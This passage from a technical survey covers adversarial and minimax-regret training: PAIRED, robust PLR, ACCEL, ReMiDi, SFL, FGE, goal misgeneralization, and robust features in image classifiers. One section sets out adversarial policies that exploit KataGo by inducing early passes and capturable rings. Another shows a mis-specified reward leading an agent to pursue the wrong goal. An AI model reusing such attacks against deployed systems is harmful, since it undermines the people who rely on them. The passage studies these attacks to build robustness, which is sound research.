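Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty but can contain worst cases that no real environment could produce. In an example that Iyengar adapts, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, but a rectangular set lets the adversary assume one mix of blue and green for the announcement and another for the reveal. If the adversary assumes no blue balls for the announcement, the ball is "not green" with probability 1/3. If it then assumes no green balls for the reveal, a ball that is not green is red with probability 1/3. The worst-case chance of red is therefore 1/9, and a cautious agent would refuse to pay 1 unit for a ticket that pays 5 units if the ball is red.

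Rectangularity can also make learning useless. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. One action leads to a reward and the other to nothing, and the adversary decides which before the start. Without memory, the agent can do no better than flip a coin each time, but with memory it can flip a coin once, see the result, and choose correctly from then on. For a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the worst-case return from 2.37 to 4.29.

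Suppose the adversary may choose again at every visit, as Iyengar notes that rectangularity allows. The agent then can't use past results to predict the next one, and a coin flip is again the best policy. Under the stronger version of rectangularity, the adversary may leave both doors empty, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. Iyengar considers an adversary that can choose again at every visit more suitable for road traffic, where conditions change before a driver returns to the same junction, than for a fast data network. This adversary is a drawback for the necessity theorems, because an agent that faces it gains nothing by finding out which environment it is in.

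### Adversaries that learn

The exact worst-case calculation requires listing the states, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues instead trained a second policy, the adversary, to disturb the agent. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), rewards the adversary when the agent does badly.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of training on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At every time step, the adversary added a twisting force to each joint. The limit on these forces rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. After that the adversary was strong enough to make the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The resulting policy also did badly when the researchers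 changed the robot's mass and friction.

An adversary can instead choose a hidden condition once, before the episode begins. Ahuja (2026), in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, studied this in the game Battleship, where the adversary places the ships and the agent fires until it has sunk them all. Because the layout stays fixed, what the agent learns from each shot remains true, which restores the value of memory that a rectangular adversary removes.

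Ahuja compared layouts drawn uniformly at random with layouts in which the ships are spread out. Agents with ordinary training needed 10.3 more shots on the spread-out layouts. Including unusual layouts in training reduced the gap to 3.1 shots with the same amount of practice. An agent can also narrow the gap by getting worse on ordinary layouts, so the gap alone is not enough to judge the training.

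Ahuja also trained an adversary to find hard layouts, which worked as intended only when the adversary had enough training. If the agent needs fewer shots against the adversary's layouts than against random ones, the search has failed, because the adversary could have chosen the random layouts. This check is noisy. On a board of 100 squares with Ahuja's numbers of test games, his general bound allows an error of about 36 shots at 95% confidence. He calls the bound conservative and uses it only as a sanity check.

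### From lowest reward to highest regret

When the adversary designs whole environments, minimizing the agent's reward produces even worse training material. In Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments, an adversary with this objective was rewarded for walling off the goal. Every action then earns the agent the same reward, so it cannot learn which actions are better.

A designer that maximizes regret has no incentive to choose a sealed maze, because no policy can do better than the agent there. The designer instead chooses a difficult maze that another policy could solve, and the agent can learn from it.

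Dennis and colleagues call the general problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and a program chooses their values for training. An environment with all its parameters set is called a level. Domain randomization draws the parameters at random, regardless of how well the agent is doing. Choosing levels to minimize the agent's reward corresponds to Wald's rule, and choosing them to maximize its regret corresponds to Savage's.

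They also proved a condition under which minimax regret produces an agent that succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose some policy succeeds in every solvable level, every failure earns 0, and every success earns between 0.6 and 1. Failing a solvable level then has a regret of at least 0.6, while even a slow success has a regret of at most 0.4, so minimax regret rules out any policy that fails a solvable level. If a slow success could earn as little as 0.1, its regret could be 0.9, and the theorem would no longer apply. Whether minimax regret avoids failures can therefore depend on how the developer sets the rewards.

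### PAIRED

Calculating regret requires the best achievable reward in each level, which nobody knows for a newly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues' method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), estimates that reward with a second agent, called the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, and a third network designs the levels.

In the maze experiments, one round of training begins with the designer placing the starting position, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Both agents then attempt the finished maze several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

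$$\widehat{\text{regret}}=\max_{\text{attempts}}(\text{antagonist's return})-\text{average}(\text{protagonist's return}).$$

If the antagonist's returns are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and the protagonist's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.5. Reinforcement learning then updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If the goal is unreachable, both agents get a return of 0, so the designer's reward is also 0.

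The levels tend to get harder as the protagonist improves, if the reward includes a bonus for speed. Suppose the protagonist fails in both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short one and 0.5 in the long one. The short maze has the higher regret, so the designer chooses it first. Once the protagonist can solve it, the long maze has the higher regret.

The theoretical guarantee requires a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three networks could do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also requires that the designer and the antagonist could not do better by changing together. Under these conditions, the designer and the antagonist act as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, and the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy over the designer's levels. Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does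 at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

They then tested the agents, without further training, on mazes designed by a person. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a reward-minimizing designer and none for agents trained with domain randomization. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs. On the hopper, PAIRED kept the task feasible and produced a policy that performed better when the robot was changed.

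### Replaying and editing levels

PAIRED must train a designer network whose reward changes whenever either agent improves. Robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the designer network with random level generation and keeps the levels with high estimated regret in a buffer.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which at each step either trains the agent on levels from the buffer or only tests it on new random levels. A new level replaces one in the buffer if it has higher regret. The agent learns only from levels in the buffer, so the buffer acts as the adversary in the minimax-regret game.

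Random generation rarely produces a long, winding maze, so ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) makes small edits to levels with high regret and keeps the edited versions that also have high regret. Over many edits, levels can become complicated.

Beukman and colleagues write that training on high-regret levels has improved performance on unfamiliar levels in several demanding domains, citing evidence that includes PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL. These gains do not extend to every task. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on tasks in which the agent must avoid unsafe states. In one task, a hopper had to recover at a small gap between two platforms, and neither PAIRED nor ACCEL concentrated its training on the gap.

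So and colleagues attribute this mainly to large errors in estimated regret, which Alexander Rutherford and colleagues had examined in 2024. If PAIRED's two agents both fail in a solvable maze, the estimate is zero, the same as for a sealed maze. Comparing the agent with its own best past result in the level also gives zero if the agent has always failed. Luck can make the estimate too high. If both agents earn 0.6 in half of their attempts and nothing in the rest, the antagonist's best return will usually be 0.6 and the protagonist's average about 0.3, so PAIRED's estimate is about 0.3 even though the agents are equally good.

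### When the worst regret cannot fall

Even with perfect estimates of regret, unavoidable regret in some levels can hide avoidable regret in others, as with the two identical rooms and the thousand mazes. Beukman and colleagues call the effect on training "regret stagnation".

Their main example uses T-shaped mazes in which the agent must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a coin flip earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. The agent can earn at most 0.9 in an ordinary maze, so its regret there never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, and the agent hardly ever practises on ordinary mazes.

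The proposed remedy, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), solves a series of games. It first trains the agent and an adversary in the usual way, until the adversary has settled on the T-mazes. It then removes those levels and freezes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in them. A new adversary looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and training changes the agent's behaviour only where it isn't frozen. ReMiDi repeats this until it has covered all levels or reached a fixed number of rounds.

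If each game reaches equilibrium, the largest regret over all levels stays at its minimum, and each round lowers the largest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. The result may still not be the best possible for those levels. For example, if the first views in an ordinary maze match those in a T-maze, the agent must keep the frozen behaviour there, even when a different first move would be better.

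In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some levels it could see which lever was correct, and it received a reward of 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. In others the answer was hidden and the rewards were ten times as large. A random guess in a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while regret in a visible level is at most 2. Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer. An agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well on hidden levels, where no agent can do better than guess, and solved every visible one.

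ReMiDi also far outperformed robust PLR on simulated walking robots when some levels required an action that the agent could not identify. Its average return was 257 for a four-legged "ant" and 321 for a "half-cheetah", compared with −50 and −19 for robust PLR. These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but Beukman and colleagues designed them to produce it. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are imperfect. Better estimates could therefore make it more common.

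ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from the levels already removed. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

### Selecting levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), gives each level the score

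$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 at a success rate of 10%, and 0.25, its maximum, at 50%. It requires no estimate of the best possible reward.

Choosing environments by this score would largely avoid the hidden levers, where a success rate of 1 in 64 gives a score of only 0.015, but not the T-mazes, where a coin flip succeeds half the time and gets the highest possible score. A 50% success rate gets the same score whether the agent has half learned a skill or the outcome depends on luck.

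SFL also drops the worst-case objective. It gives a solvable level a score of 0 if the agent always fails there, even though that level may have the highest regret. The agent may learn to solve the level after practising on easier ones, but the method does not guarantee this. In So and colleagues' hopper task, SFL, like PAIRED and ACCEL, had difficulty concentrating on the gap.

### Convergence and unknown feasibility

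The minimax-regret guarantees apply at equilibrium, and Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures that training reaches it. A very simple game shows why. The agent chooses a number $x$ between −1 and 1 to make $xy$ as large as possible, and the adversary chooses $y$ in the same range to make it as small as possible. At the equilibrium, both are 0. If the players take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, then

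$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x,$$

and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. For $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The players circle the equilibrium and move away from it until they reach the limits of the range.

So and colleagues' method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), makes the update more stable by training the agent on an average over all the worst cases found so far, rather than only the latest one. In the simple game, this leads to the equilibrium. A proof from online learning theory shows that the players' average choices converge under certain conditions, including an exact search for the worst case and an objective that is concave for the agent and convex for the adversary. So and colleagues acknowledge that their deep-learning tasks may not meet these conditions and describe a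 convergence proof for such tasks as an open challenge.

Ahuja's theorem, which is exact, shows that an equilibrium exists in his version of Battleship, but not that a neural network will find it. The equilibrium exists because the game has a finite number of layouts and possible histories, so the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter if the agent may randomize among policies. For any given agent, at least one of the basic distributions that the adversary mixes is a worst distribution.

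FGE also deals with impossible environments without estimating regret. A car on ice may be able to stop at one speed but certain to crash at a higher one, and the developer does not know the speed at which a crash becomes unavoidable. If the adversary can choose an impossible case, every policy has the same worst result, so FGE looks for the largest set of conditions in which safety is possible and a policy that is safe throughout that set.

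FGE learns from experience which conditions are feasible. In a deterministic simulator, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. FGE trains a classifier that accounts for this asymmetry. The policy trains partly on conditions that the classifier does not yet consider feasible and partly on feasible conditions where it does badly. On the hopper task, FGE eventually devoted a third of its samples to the gap and learned to cross it safely.

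For pass-or-fail tasks, this objective is closely related to minimax regret. Failure has a regret of 1 in a feasible condition and 0 in an impossible one, so an adversary that maximizes regret would also ignore impossible conditions. In So and colleagues' formulation, the policy also receives the parameters that define the current condition. This matches Richens and Everitt's assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred, and it removes the regret that a policy cannot avoid when two conditions look the same.

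FGE had the highest safety rate in the comparison, and its policies covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best earlier method's policies did. The evaluation counted a condition as feasible only if at least one of the methods had made it safe, so it left out any feasible conditions where all of them failed. These could include the true worst case.

### How wide the sets are

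A level generator can produce a huge number of environments that all differ in the same few ways. A grid of 169 squares with one starting square, one goal and either a wall or empty floor on every other square allows about $5\times10^{54}$ mazes. None of them contains a locked door, a moving obstacle or a slippery floor. A better search can find harder mazes on this grid, but it cannot add features that the generator has no parameter for.

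The sets still resemble the one in Richens and Everitt's theorems more closely than a pixel ball does. Fixing a wall's position or a robot's mass before the episode is a local intervention, and different choices require different actions. The forces on the hopper's joints are not local interventions if the adversary chooses them based on the robot's current movement.

What an agent must learn depends on which parameters vary. To have low regret in every maze, it needs to know how its movements work and remember where it has been. If gravity is the same in every level, the agent can do well without knowing how weaker gravity would change its movements.

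Low regret is also hard to achieve within a narrow set of environments. PAIRED agents failed in 60% of Labyrinth trials and 82% of Maze trials, although both environments contain only the kinds of walls and goals the agents had seen in training. Their regret was far above the small bound the necessity theorems require. The theorem on goal-conditioned agents also requires competence at a large family of goals, but each of these agents has only one goal.

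By 2026, the environments had become more varied in appearance and physics, but a list of parameters still defined each set. Tests by So and colleagues included a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a lunar lander that the agent observed through colour images. The largest set of lander conditions had nine parameters. FGE still outperformed the other methods there, which suggests that its search can handle more dimensions than a simple maze-and-obstacle example would show, although the simulator still covers only the conditions that those nine parameters can describe.

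A learned generator could produce scenes that no programmer had described. As with Robey's model of weather, a search for bad cases would favour the generator's mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the generator can also get the consequences of an action wrong. If a generated bridge holds a robot that would be too heavy for a real one, the agent learns the wrong consequence, and the mistake does not show up in the measured regret.

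Worst-case training also can't distinguish between goals that earn the same reward in every available level. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, the goal is a green square. If every level marks the goal this way, an agent that seeks green squares and one that seeks the goal have the same regret in every level. This ambiguity underlies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. An adversary can expose the difference only if it can move the green marking and the reward separately.

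## Tests of agents trained against adversaries

In theory, an adversary that can separate the reward from its usual marker should prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim and tests it in three small grid worlds.

### Levels that separate two goals

Their main example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for almost the same behaviour during most of training, such as reaching the corner.

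Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training there never penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Other policies that are best for the proxy goal may still do well on the true goal. For example, if walls seal off the corner, no policy can reach it, so policies that go to the cheese and policies that avoid it are equally good for the proxy goal.

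### What the two theorems say

Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels in use. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The first theorem concerns training that gets within $e$ of the best possible average return. If $\alpha\le e$, some policy meets this standard and still pursues the proxy goal wherever the two goals conflict. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so

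$$\text{shortfall in training}\le\alpha\le e, \qquad \text{shortfall in use}>\beta C.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use. This is another instance of the $e/p$ bound, with the distinguishing levels as the rare case. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

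The second theorem applies to a policy whose largest regret over all levels is within $e$ of the smallest achievable value. Such a policy's average return in use is within $e$ of the best possible for any mix of levels. The theorem assumes that the policy observes the whole level, so a single policy could act perfectly in every level and the smallest achievable value is zero. The largest regret is therefore at most $e$, and no average of regrets can exceed the largest. The proof does not use the proxy goal, so the result holds for every proxy, including unforeseen ones. Conversely, a policy within $e$ of the best return under every mix of levels is within $e$ of minimax regret.

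The theorems differ less than they appear to, because the same $e$ is much harder to reach for the worst case than for the average. Average-case training would also exclude the proxy policy if it were accurate enough. If distinguishing levels make up 0.1% of training and the proxy policy loses 0.5 in each, its average shortfall is 0.0005, so training that gets closer than 0.0005 to the best average excludes it. The advantage of minimax regret is that the required accuracy doesn't depend on how rare the levels are, provided the adversary can find them. If the adversary's levels always come within $\eta$ of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens from $e$ to $e+\eta$.

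Hidden information weakens the guarantee further, because the bound grows by the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret over all levels and the smallest achievable regret on the levels in use. In the earlier example of two identical rooms and a thousand solvable mazes, that difference is 0.5, so an agent could lose 0.5 in every maze without violating the theorem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a refinement like Beukman and colleagues'.

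### Three grid worlds

The experiments used 13-by-13-square mazes that the mouse could see in full. In the third world, opening a chest uses up a key, so keys are useful but have no value of their own. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed for training on randomly drawn levels to start producing the intended behaviour.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by random sampling |
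|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. They compared random sampling with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each of these methods used one of two estimates of regret. The ordinary estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from its best past return in the level. The other subtracts it from the true maximum return, which a separate program calculates by solving the maze.

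At shares below those in the table, agents trained by random sampling went to the corner or the dish in distinguishing levels, or carried more keys than they could use. They still did well on ordinary levels, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than incompetence.

The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner world, all of them produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower rates. ACCEL with the true maximum produced it in all three worlds at every rate above zero, including 0.001%. At that rate, under the paper's settings, random sampling in the two cheese worlds would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels out of roughly 1.6 million.

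In the dish world, training with random sampling beyond the usual 200 million steps fixed the problem only gradually at a rate of 0.1%. At lower rates, agents trained this way for 1.5 billion steps were still less reliable than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

The exact thresholds are weak evidence about other tasks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish easier to learn in the dish world. They marked its position in six layers of the mouse's input and the cheese's in only one. When the dish and the cheese each had one layer, even random sampling was fairly robust. The successful methods also left some failures. In a test that moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents failed to collect it in certain positions.

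### Where the search failed

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with the ordinary regret estimate did worse than random sampling. An agent rarely gets a high return by luck when there are only three chests, so its best past return is a poor estimate of the best possible return. Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.8, but the agent has averaged 1.0 and never got more than 1.2. The estimated regret is 0.2, although the true regret is 1.8. An ordinary level in which the agent's returns vary more can easily have a higher estimate, so the adversary prioritizes that level instead. Robust PLR used the same estimate, but ACCEL also fills its buffer with edited copies of the levels it selects, which probably made the error worse.

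Robust PLR can replay only levels that its generator has drawn, so it has no distinguishing levels to amplify when the generator produces them at a rate of 0%. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments, because its edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese or the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese and the dish, or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels. The outcome therefore depended on which levels the search could reach as well as on the objective.

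Another adversary looked for levels with low returns instead of high regret. In the corner world, usually about 80% of the levels it chose were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of random ordinary levels. Agents trained against it did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### The reward in rare levels

Both theorems measure success by the reward function as written, and the reward was correct in every level of the experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly the unusual situations the method depends on.

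Such an error can do more harm under regret-based training than under random sampling. Suppose a camera detects whether the mouse has reached the cheese, and in one level in 10,000 it mistakes a yellow tile for cheese. In those levels, a mouse that goes to the real cheese gets no reward, so its measured regret is high. Random sampling rarely visits them, so the mistake has almost no effect. A regret-maximizing adversary replays them until the mouse learns to go to yellow tiles. The second theorem still holds, but it guarantees good performance on the wrong goal. DRO has the same problem with mislabelled examples.

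Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and encourage safe behaviour there. Such methods would need a way to recognize these levels. For example, a person could check the reward in the levels that the adversary selects most often.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a harder test because the adversary is an opponent who can make any legal move. The rules also define the reward exactly, so it has no errors. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. This resembles adversarial training because the opponent improves along with the program. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

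*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether KataGo had come close to this ideal. The researchers froze the program and trained a second network to beat it. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It first won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when to pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

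Repeating the attack produced a different strategy. The adversary coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97% of its games against a KataGo that examined about 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

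The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

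KataGo therefore played extremely well on average but had a weakness that was easy to exploit. Self-play rarely exposed it, because a copy of KataGo has the same weakness and no incentive to build a trap that neither side recognizes. Wang and colleagues had expected Go systems to be unusually hard to attack, since they train against an opponent from the start.

### What adversarial training fixed in Go

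In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its self-play training so that 0.08% of games started from handwritten positions with the cyclic attack already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks and tried two other defences. One was nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to resist the current adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines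 their results with those of Wang and colleagues. It also includes a figure for the December 2023 network, taken from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Handwritten positions (May 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Handwritten positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
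| Handwritten positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Handwritten positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| More positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

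The rows come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the increase from 27% to 56% does not show that KataGo became weaker. Each figure is a lower limit on how often the best possible attack would win.

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network's input marks moves forbidden by this rule, so KataGo had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

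Iterated training protected KataGo against adversaries it had already faced. After each round, it beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games when searching 256 positions per move, and it also beat the earlier ones. The new network was harder to exploit than the undefended one when it used more search, but not when it used little. At 256 positions per move, a newly trained adversary passed a 60% win rate against it after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended program.

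All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues report that human players find these differences subtle and defend equally well against each version. The program seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule for why a ring can be captured. The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play was.

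Nine adversaries are a small sample of possible attacks. Finding them took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues recommend attack methods that need less computation and could supply many more examples. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent fails and does not require training an adversary network. It also describes MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and environments together because an opponent that is harmless in one environment may be dangerous in another. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of varied strategies rather than a single copy of the program.

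In April 2026, KataGo's training website announced a new, very strong large model. A brief search found no published adversarial test of any network released after May 2024, so it is unclear whether current versions still have the weakness.

The results in Go and in the grid-world mazes are compatible. In the mazes, the simple change of moving the cheese exposed the wrong goal, and the network could easily represent the cheese's position. In Go, an attacker has to prepare a trap over many moves, and the traps come in many forms. Minimax regret would rule out both failures, but only if the adversary can find them and the network learns something more general from them than the individual examples.

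### Looking inside the agents

These tests measure behaviour, so, like the necessity theorems, they cannot distinguish an agent with an internal map of the maze from one that works like a lookup table. The same brief search found no study that looked for a world model or causal structure inside agents trained by environment design.

The closest evidence comes from KataGo, whose training on handwritten positions resembles training on chosen levels. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. On the position with the complete ring, an adversarially trained network differed from the original in those same channels, in much the same way as the original's activations had differed when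 the ring was broken.

Adversarial training thus seems to have altered a specific part of how KataGo processes rings. Establishing that those channels determine its moves would require altering them directly, as in the Othello experiment. Even if altering them changed its moves, that would not show that the network had a general concept of a ring, because new rings often defeated later versions.

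Behavioural tests can also measure more than an agent's usual reward. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces WorldTest, in which an agent first explores an environment without rewards and then faces a new task in a modified version of it. The test makes no assumption about how the agent stores its knowledge. It does not target agents trained by environment design, and many of them would need changes to take it because they learned a single task with a fixed reward. A useful experiment would train otherwise identical agents on either random or high-regret levels, then compare their performance on new tasks and what their activations represent.

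## What features robust image classifiers learn

Researchers have studied the insides of adversarially trained image classifiers much more closely than those of agents trained on adversarial levels. Their central claim is that robust training changes which patterns a network relies on. In the linear examples above, the adversary made weak but consistent inputs not worth using. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that something similar happens in deep networks, because photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people can't see.

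### Useful features, robust and non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if some of the correlation survives the worst perturbation of every image:

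$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{x'\in S_x} y\,f(x')\Bigr]\;\ge\;\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the adversary can push its correlation with the label below zero. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, another has 0.3, and the adversary can change the value of either by 0.5. The first can drop only to 0.3, so it is robust, while the second can drop to −0.2, so it is non-robust. If the adversary could change them by only 0.1, both would be robust, so whether a feature is robust depends on the uncertainty set.

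Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature, because it considers only how well they predict the label. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on the second.

### Filtering the training images

If non-robust features make ordinary networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network adversarially with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 brightness levels. For each training image $x$, they then picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's activations nearly matched those for $x$:

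$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

Here $g$ gives the activations in the last layer before classification. The altered image received the label of $x$. Its starting point was unrelated to that label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label. Ordinary training on the altered images then produced a new network. The table gives percent accuracy on the original test images.

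| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Filtered through a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| The same, starting from noise | Ordinary | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

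In the control (last row), filtering through an ordinary network gave no robustness, so the alteration procedure alone can't explain the gain. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture, which suggests that the filtered images don't merely encode the first network's weights.

Filtered images are still a poor substitute for adversarial training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 to test networks trained on such images, and reported a robust accuracy of about 12% in one comparison. In a replication by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), published in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network reached 83.2% and 61.6% under the same attacks.

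Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to the return of non-robust features. They repeated the filtering with the network trained on filtered images, and the resulting pictures mostly resembled their starting points, as they do with an ordinary network. A dataset therefore does not determine which features a network learns from it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that this is because a non-robust feature may respond to a small, highly predictive part of something people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, filtering that preserves the dog would also preserve its nose.

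### Learning from images with the wrong labels

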